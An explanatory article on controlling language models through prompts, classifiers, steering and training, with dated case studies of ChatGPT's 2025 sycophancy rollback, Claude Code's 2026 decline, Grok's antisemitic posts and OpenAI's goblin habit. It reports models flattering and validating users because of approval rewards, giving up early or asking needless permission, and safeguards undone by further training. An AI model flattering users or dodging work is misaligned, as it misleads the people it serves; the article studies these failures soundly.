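# Controlling language models at inference time or at training time: how fast each can be changed, and what lasts

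## Controlling a language model while it answers or while it is trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is and picking one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies that build them need ways to control the answers, for instance to make a model refuse dangerous requests or keep to a certain tone. An inference-time control acts each time the model answers a query. It can be a written instruction placed before the user's text, a separate program that checks the text going in or out, or an adjustment to the model's internal activity. A training-time control acts earlier, through the examples and rewards from which the model learns, and its effect becomes part of the model.

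Controlling a language model while it answers and controlling it while it is trained differ in speed, in what remains once the control is removed, and in how long a developer takes to find and repair a mistake. When a new version of ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions late on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

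### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and together the weights determine how the network responds to a given text. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network examples, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights a little to reduce the error. The Greek letter θ (theta) conventionally stands for all the weights of a model.

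Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns grammar and facts by predicting an enormous body of text. Developers run this stage for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The resulting base model continues text competently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

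Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative importance shapes the model's behaviour.

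*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, gives a timeline for the version with 32 billion weights. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the model's evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 chips, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9. During post-training, the team repeated each stage with different settings. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one lost to technical instability. Commercial laboratories have far more hardware, but they also train larger models and run longer checks before release, so these numbers are only a rough guide to scale.

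Inference happens after training, when someone uses the model. The weights θ stay the same however many queries the model answers, unless its developer collects some of those conversations and trains on them. A product such as ChatGPT also contains software around the model, including a chat interface, web access and content filters, and many inference-time controls are part of that software.

### Where each control acts

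The most familiar inference-time control is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text at every query. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, starts every conversation in its Claude apps with one and revises it periodically, according to its documentation page *System prompts*. The revisions do not apply to developers who use Claude through its programming interface, so the same weights can behave differently depending on how a person reaches them. The software developer Simon Willison keeps a dated history of the published prompts. Anthropic changed the instructions for the model Haiku 4.5 without replacing the model. The prompt dates from 15 October 2025 and has an updated version from 18 January 2026, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*.

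A classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that labels text, for example as allowed or not allowed. It can block a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A steering vector instead changes the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process text. To make one, researchers can run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, say polite and rude, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations when the model processes later queries. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets how strongly it applies. A negative α weakens the trait.

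*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides training-free methods into those that act at the input, internal and output levels. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides them into those that apply before, during and after the model generates its text. Training-free methods are not quite the same as inference-time methods. Si and colleagues exclude anything that requires gradients (the error signals that guide training), even for an auxiliary model. Their definition therefore leaves out a trained classifier, although it acts on each query and does not change the main model. They also include some direct edits to the weights, which last beyond the query. To compare speed and permanence, it is more useful to sort methods by whether they change the weights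 of the answering model.

To control a model through training, a developer can remove documents on a subject from the pretraining text, write or select fine-tuning examples that show the desired behaviour, or change the rewards so that different answers score highly. Data curation means choosing, filtering and writing training examples.

A little notation makes the contrast exact. Let x be the user's text and y the answer. Then p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces y in response to x. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each one conditional on x and on the tokens before it. The two kinds of control change different parts of this expression:

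- inference-time control: p(y | x, c; θ)
- training-time control: p(y | x; θ′)

In the first line, c is the control, which can be a prompt, a classifier's rule or a steering vector, and y is the final answer the user receives. The weights are unchanged, so the developer has to supply c with every query. The second line has no c because the change is in the new weights θ′, so it is present whenever anyone runs the model.

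A developer can turn control by prompt into control by training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did this for 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona and put them in the system prompt of a capable "teacher" model. The teacher answered a set of questions, and a smaller "student" model answered the same questions without the prompt. The researchers then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, so behaviour that had depended on the teacher's system prompt became part of the student's weights. After that, they had the student write thousands of reflections and conversations in character, and trained it on those too. The resulting personas withstood prompts designed to break the role better than personas created with a system prompt or a steering vector,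 with little or no loss on common tests of ability. The three students had only 4 to 8 billion weights, and how far the result extends to the largest commercial models is an open question.

Something similar happens in products. The system prompt for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model's training data ended too early and it would otherwise deny this. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the line was gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. The fact had moved from c into θ′. A line against using the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was also gone, which Willison thought was probably because the new model no longer had the habit. By September that line was in the prompt for a different Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, so if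 training had removed the habit from Opus 4.7, it had not done so for every later model.

### Update time, persistence and the feedback loop

Update time is the time between deciding on a change and the change reaching users. It is similar to change lead time in software engineering, which *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) defines as the time from code commit to successful deployment. DORA is a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software. Update time starts earlier than change lead time, at the decision. With a language model, most of the wait may come before there is anything to deploy, while the developer gathers data and trains the model.

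Persistence is the share of a control's effect that remains after the control is removed. Computing it requires measuring the model's behaviour on the same set of test queries before the control is applied, while it is applied, and after it is removed.

persistence = (behaviour after removal − behaviour before) / (behaviour under the control − behaviour before)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of a set of harmful requests, 90% under some control, and 70% after the developer removes the control. The control added 80 percentage points and 60 of them remain, so its persistence is 60/80, or 0.75. Persistence is 0 if the behaviour returns fully to where it started and 1 if none of the effect is lost. It is negative if the model ends up refusing less than it did at the start. The measure only makes sense for a control with a clear effect, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero and the result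 is mostly noise.

When a purely inference-time control c is removed, the model returns to p(y | x; θ), so persistence in a fresh conversation is 0. But in a conversation already under way, the answers the model wrote under c are part of x and can still influence what follows. And if the developer trains a model on answers produced under the control, as Maiya and colleagues did deliberately, the effect passes into the weights.

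Removing a training-time control can mean two things. It can mean that a developer stops applying the control, for instance by dropping a reward from the next round of training. The effect then stays in the weights unless later training happens to weaken it, which may happen in products whose developers keep fine-tuning them. It can also mean that someone tries to undo the effect by training the model in the opposite direction. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training this takes. Researchers usually count it in steps, each of which is one update of the weights.

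A control can persist well but resist tampering poorly. A habit of refusing may last as long as nobody trains against it, yet disappear after a short burst of hostile training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred training steps or fewer, whereas the paper's own models, pretrained on filtered text, resisted for up to 10,000. This tampering is mainly a concern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A person with the weights can also remove the system prompt and the classifier without any training, and the developer cannot roll back copies that other people already have.

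The feedback loop is the full cycle of noticing a fault, finding its cause, making a change, releasing it and seeing the result. It has four stages whose durations add up:

feedback loop = detection + diagnosis + change + release

Seeing the result is then the detection stage of the next round. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter on keeping large online services running, defines detection time as the time from the start of the impact to the moment the incident is visible to an operator. The impact starts when customers first feel the effect, even if the company's monitoring missed it. Update time is the change stage plus the release stage. The stages need not come in strict order, since a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version of the model or prompt, can go ahead before anyone has worked out the cause.

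A fast update may therefore shorten the loop less than expected. Suppose, in another invented case, that a fault goes unnoticed for ten days and takes two more to diagnose. A prompt edit that is live within an hour closes the loop in a little over 12 days, while a nine-day round of post-training closes it in 21. The prompt edit is more than 200 times faster as an update, but it shortens the whole loop by only about two fifths.

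Detection is slow partly because changes have side effects that nobody is checking for. Si and colleagues tried eight training-free methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Methods that work on the input, such as added safety instructions, tended to reduce unsafe answers, but they could also worsen truthfulness and bias and make the models refuse more harmless requests. Internal methods such as steering did better on truthfulness and bias but often made the models less useful in general. Of the 27 earlier papers they surveyed, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe answers or block attacks, and few of the 27 examined such side effects.

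### A rating of ease and depth

Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that governments and companies can turn alignment methods (techniques for making models behave as intended) into tools of censorship. They rate the available controls by what each requires and how deeply it affects the model.

| | Pretraining filtering | Post-training | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | pretraining pipeline | model weights | runtime access |
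| Computing resources | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of modification | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

They argue that a company can rewrite a system prompt instantly and at almost no cost, but that neither a prompt nor a classifier changes the model's underlying knowledge or tendencies. Post-training changes the weights, but in their view it does so more shallowly than pretraining, and further training or clever prompting can defeat it. Filtering the pretraining data requires training the model again from scratch, but the model then cannot produce the missing information unless someone supplies it later, through post-training or in the prompt.

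The two researchers based the table's ratings on their own judgement and took no measurements. The row for depth combines three things: whether an effect outlasts its control, how well it withstands deliberate retraining, and how much of the model's knowledge it touches. A control rated "superficial" can still have a strong effect. Ball and Hackemann describe how xAI's chatbot Grok, after being instructed to be more "politically incorrect", gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler, apparently because of a few changed lines in a prompt.

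Pan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the last two columns differ as much as they seem to. They cite URIAL, a method in which a single system prompt and three worked examples brought untuned models to about the level of fine-tuned ones, and an earlier study, LIMA, which suggested that fine-tuning for alignment is itself a rather superficial change. If so, a good prompt can achieve much of what post-training does. But matching behaviour while the prompt is in place doesn't show what happens once it is removed or a user pushes against it. The persona experiments of Maiya and colleagues suggest that training holds up better when users push.

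Dated cases could show that the ratings are wrong. If they are right, a prompt edit should reach users within hours and have no lasting effect once the developer removes it. A habit from post-training should take longer to instill and should persist through later prompt changes, and a gap in the pretraining data should remain despite determined attempts to fill it. The table omits how long it takes to discover that a change was a mistake, so a control rated easy to modify could still expose users to a fault for weeks.

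## Repairing live products: ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a dated account of how they repaired a language model that people were already using, and the dates show how long the stages of the feedback loop took. OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT in April 2025, when newly trained weights caused the fault. Anthropic's covers Claude Code, its tool for writing and changing software, in March and April 2026. Those problems came from instructions, settings and program code that act while the model is answering, not from the weights.

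### ChatGPT, 24 to 29 April 2025

GPT-4o had run in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released several major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. OpenAI began rolling out the April 2025 update on Thursday the 24th and finished by Friday. Friday's entry in the *Model Release Notes* lists better choices about which memories to save, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering, and promised a fix.

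OpenAI's staff watched usage data and user feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. The model praised people too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

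Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt. The old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the two, using copies that an outsider had extracted from the model. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had made the old wording look like the cause by announcing the edit as an "antidote" to a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI believes the edit still removed much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurement of how much.

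On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. Free users had it by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI spread the change over around 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the end of the rollback. OpenAI took roughly three of those days to notice the fault and decide that it was serious. It edited the prompt on the day it made that decision, and the rollback took one more day. The repair was quick partly because the fault was easy to see. Anyone who read a few of the answers could spot the flattery, and within days a great many people had complained about it in public.

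### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, including a new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, adjustments to memory and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

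A small calculation shows how an extra reward can have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose that the total reward for an answer is

R = w·q + (1 − w)·u

where q is its score on the primary signal, u is its score for user approval, and w is the weight on the primary signal. A candid answer scores q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one scores q = 0.6 and u = 0.9. With w = 0.8 the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w = 0.6 the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips at w = 2/3, although neither answer has changed, and from that point on training makes flattery more likely whenever two such answers compete. The numbers here are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

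Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model.

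The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on those ratings. OpenAI also conceded that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may like compliments at first and later find them irritating, but a brief test mostly records their early reactions.

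OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a procedure it calls "vibe checks". Before any member of the public had used this model, some of these staff thought it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI had no rule that let such doubts stop a release, so it had to choose between them and the favourable numbers. It launched the model, and has since called that the wrong decision.

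OpenAI's remedies were mostly meant to detect problems. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to base its training feedback more on long-term satisfaction, which should be a better signal but takes longer to collect.

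### Old weights, new weights and new instructions

The ChatGPT repair used a remedy that fits neither of the two families of control. A rollback changes the weights, so it reaches whatever the update had built into the model, but it involves no training. Let θ stand for the weights before the update, θ′ for the weights after it, and c for the system prompt. The developer then has three options:

- prompt edit: p(y | x, c′; θ′), with new instructions c′ and the faulty weights still in place
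- rollback: p(y | x, c; θ), with the old weights brought back from storage
- retraining: p(y | x, c; θ″), with weights that have never existed before

The prompt edit is the fastest fix, but it leaves the learned tendency in place and has to counteract it on every query. During the incident, The Decoder reported, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and can't simply be switched off. As Interconnects (2025) notes, the version OpenAI released in April had new weights as well as a new system prompt. OpenAI replaced the weights within a day of editing the prompt, which suggests that it did not consider the edit enough.

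A rollback also does not have to wait for a diagnosis. On 2 May, three days after the old model had returned, OpenAI was still calling its explanation an early assessment. Retraining requires a theory of what went wrong, because developers must decide which data or rewards to change, and testing that theory takes a lot of compute. If three changes to training may have interacted, testing every combination takes 2³ = 8 training runs.

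A rollback undoes everything in an update, so OpenAI lost the improvements to memory and problem-solving along with the flattery. A rollback can also only return to a version that exists and works well with the current product. This makes it less useful against a habit that develops over several model generations, such as the tendency of OpenAI's models to bring up goblins in 2025 and 2026, because the last version without it may be badly out of date.

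Training new weights takes longer. When OpenAI announced the rollback, it was still testing new fixes and revising its training methods. Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, although the coding company Cursor has since cut a retraining cycle to about five hours. OpenAI's release notes list no newly trained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT after the rollback. The only later improvement they list is a 12 May edit to the model's system instructions so that it would use the image generator when asked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If the notes are complete, the rollback was the permanent repair for GPT-4o, and anything OpenAI learned about training against sycophancy reached users only in other models.

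A few weeks later, OpenAI also rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller model. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI withdrew it on 6 June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI was already counting these flags, so it did not have to wait for public complaints, whereas it had no such count for sycophancy in April.

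### Claude Code, 4 March to 20 April 2026

Claude Code runs a Claude model inside a program that decides what the model sees and how long it may reason. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three changes in that program. All three acted at inference time and left the model's weights unchanged. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

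| Change | Live | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Anthropic restored the old default after complaints |
| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions, on every turn because of a bug | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Engineers found the bug and corrected the code |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Anthropic removed the line after a broader test |

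The lowered effort setting lasted the longest of the three and was the easiest to reverse. Claude Code sends an effort value with each request, which controls how long the model reasons before acting. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, so the company made it the default and told users why. People soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting more visible and easier to change, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed its decision only after more complaints.

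For much of those 34 days, Anthropic knew what it had changed and had heard that users disliked the result, but it had not yet concluded that the trade-off was a bad one. OpenAI was also slow to reverse a bad change, and had less excuse. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 at two settings in ChatGPT and, by mistake, at a third one called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later, although a single edit could fix the setting.

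The bug in Claude Code was harder to find. During a long task, the program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later see why it made each change. Anthropic wanted to clear out old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a coding error, the program kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it was doing the work, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The error also prevented effective use of the cache, which stores already processed text so that repeated requests cost less. This is probably why some people used up their allowance unusually fast.

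The faulty code had passed reviews by people and automated tools, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to discover and confirm the cause, about half of the 15 days the bug was live. Engineers later asked two Claude models to review the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

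The length limit is the clearest case of an ordinary prompt edit going wrong. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, and Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code to suit it a few weeks before its release. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to keep text between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a program) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no problems, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations on versions of the prompt with individual lines removed. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release.

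This prompt edit took weeks to prepare and four days to withdraw, although editing a prompt is supposed to be the fastest way for a developer to control a model. A developer can delete a sentence in minutes, but most of the time went on finding out what the sentence did.

Small losses in performance are hard to detect partly because of sampling noise. If a model solves a proportion p of test tasks, and the developer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of n tasks each, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(2p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and 500 tasks per version, this is about 3.2 percentage points, so a real loss of 3 points is no bigger than the usual noise. To bring the standard error down to half the size of the loss, the developer needs about 2,200 tasks per version. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a modest set of tests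 can still easily miss a loss of this size, particularly if only some kinds of task suffer.

Complaints were an unreliable signal as well. Anthropic began looking into them in early March and at first could not tell them apart from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so from outside they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. The bug and the lowered effort setting overlapped for twelve days, and none of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April.

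Some users measured the decline themselves. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of the company's coding sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026). An automatic check for Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission found no cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards. The timing fits Anthropic's account fairly well, except that Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before the first of the three changes. The security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in code quality, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 3%, which is the effect of a single line on a single evaluation, but it suggests that some customers experienced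 a much worse decline than the company's tests picked up.

Anthropic was also slow to tell its customers. According to Nolan, its executives first attributed the trouble to deliberate changes listed in its public changelog, and the full explanation came only on 23 April. TrustedSec's chief executive, Dave Kennedy, welcomed the effort but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three earlier infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The problems included requests sent to the wrong servers, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. Neither the prompts nor the training caused these problems, but finding and fixing the bugs still took weeks.

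### Making prompt changes slower on purpose

After the 2026 faults, Anthropic added steps between writing a change and releasing it to everyone. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now goes through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Engineers continue to run ablations, removing one line at a time and measuring the effect. A change intended for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that might make the model less intelligent also gets a soak period, in which it runs for a while before Anthropic treats it as safe, and a gradual rollout to users. More of the company's staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

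The ablations can reveal interactions between changes, a problem both companies had run into. OpenAI tested its training changes separately, and those tests did not predict how the changes would behave together. Anthropic's length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one change from the finished version can reveal such an effect because the other changes are still there to interact with it, while adding that change alone to the old version cannot. This is practical for a prompt, since each ablation only requires the model to answer the test questions again, but ablating a training change requires a new training run each time.

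Waiting longer would not have been enough by itself, because Anthropic had already tested the length limit for weeks with evaluations too narrow to expose the problem. The broader set found it. Gradual release also has limits. Suppose a company gives a faulty prompt to 5% of its users instead of all of them. If people need four days to notice and report the fault either way, the smaller release cuts the harm by a factor of twenty. But if the company needs a certain number of sessions to distinguish the fault from noise, it will collect them twenty times more slowly, and roughly the same number of people will have had a bad session by the time it knows. The gain then comes afterwards, because fewer users are affected while engineers look for the cause.

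These measures give up some of the speed that makes prompt edits attractive, but that seems worthwhile for ordinary adjustments. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit was a reasonable exception because the existing behaviour was already harmful and a rollback was about to follow.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Because a company can change a prompt for all users at once, a bad change can do harm immediately. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries and business software. xAI called the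 edit unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process. The statement didn't say when the edit was reversed, but the replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI promised stricter review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts so that the public could check every change.

In July the mistake came from the surrounding software. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an xAI update to code that feeds the bot added a set of obsolete instructions to its prompt, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted its praise of Hitler, and then xAI switched the bot off on X. Its engineers removed instructions one by one to find the harmful ones, and blamed three lines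 that told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human. xAI deleted the whole set and turned the bot back on that Saturday, Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, after about four days offline. The company's explanation may also be incomplete. By 6 July, Grok's prompt already contained a separate instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, and xAI removed it on 8 July, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. The line about offending people, which xAI did blame, appears nowhere in its published prompt history, as Willison noticed, so the public checking that xAI had promised in May could not have caught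 it.

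## The goblin habit in OpenAI's models, 2025 to 2026

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives several examples, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins", from an answer one user received. The habit did much less harm than ChatGPT's flattery or Grok's antisemitic posts, but it lasted for months and passed from one model to the next. The main account of its cause is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026).

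### The first counts

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

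A rise of 175% means 2.75 times the earlier rate, but OpenAI didn't publish either rate. The word could have gone from one answer in a hundred thousand to nearly three, or from one in a thousand to nearly three. The habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI allows for this, and some users had noticed it for at least a year by April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time, and it describes no further action until the following March.

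GPT-5.4 Thinking reached ChatGPT on 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Mentions of creatures then rose more steeply, and some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI looked at where in ChatGPT the words were appearing. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" called for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

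Those two percentages give the concentration per response:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. That seems right, but a prompt asking for playful language could produce some of the concentration without special training. The prompt could not be the whole explanation, though, because a third of the mentions came from conversations in which nobody had chosen Nerdy.

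### From one personality to all of them

OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow the personality prompts had amplified the habit. To check, its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent (a program in which a model reads, writes and runs code), to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

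This percentage shows how often the reward favoured creatures, but not how strongly. A tiny preference in three quarters of the datasets would give the same figure as a large one. OpenAI calls the rewards "particularly high" but gives no scores.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it could affect other conversations because the model uses the same parameters θ with or without that prompt. During training, the model wrote answers y to a task x with the Nerdy prompt c in front, so the reward acted on p(y | x, c; θ), and each update changed θ. OpenAI has not described anything in the training that kept the model's other answers from changing.

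OpenAI tested for such a transfer by tracking goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins appeared in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.03% of other answers, and both rates doubled, the Nerdy rate would gain 2 percentage points and the other rate only 0.03. The habit would still have spread to ordinary conversations, which are far more numerous.

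A simple change to the model would produce this pattern. The model computes each token's probability from a score. If training adds a constant b to the score for "goblin", a small probability of that word grows by a factor of about e^b after any prompt, so b = 0.69 roughly doubles it. OpenAI has published no analysis of the model's internals, so this is only one mechanism that fits.

The habit could also spread through the training data. OpenAI describes a loop that starts with the reward for playful answers. Some of those answers contain creature words, so the model uses the words more often. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on some of its own answers, which makes it even more likely to use the words. Once the words are in the fine-tuning set, any model trained on it learns to copy them, even without the reward.

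OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A simplified version of the loop shows why a developer might need two training remedies. Let g be the share of one model's answers that contain a creature word, and g′ the share for the next model:

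g′ = r · k · g

Here k is the factor by which the reward raises the share during training, and r is the fraction of the habit that survives into the next model through reused answers. With k = 1.5 and r = 1, the share grows to 2.25 times its starting level in two generations. If the developer then deletes the reward, k becomes 1 and the share stops growing but does not fall. To reduce it, the developer also has to lower r, for example by cleaning the data.

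OpenAI has not measured how much of the spread came from the shared weights and how much from the reused answers. To separate the two, it would have to train one model with the reward but without the reused answers, and another with the reused answers but without the reward. It reports no such runs. GPT-5.5's training set contained goblin-laden data, which shows that the loop could operate but not how strong it was.

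There is some outside evidence that the order of training matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) based one experiment on this case, training small open models to mention goblins. A model trained only under a persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its answers with that prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. When the researchers first trained the habit with no system prompt, the same persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Goblins in a general fine-tuning set could act as that first stage. However, these models learned by imitation and not from rewards, and every training example contained the word, so the numbers can't be carried over to ChatGPT.

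### Four remedies

OpenAI used two remedies that act on each query and two that act through training.

| Remedy | When | What it fixed | Models it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | 17 March 2026 | The prompt that drew out most of the mentions | Models already in ChatGPT, including GPT-5.4 |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | Undated, between the GPT-5.4 launch and 29 April | The incentive in later training | Models trained afterwards |
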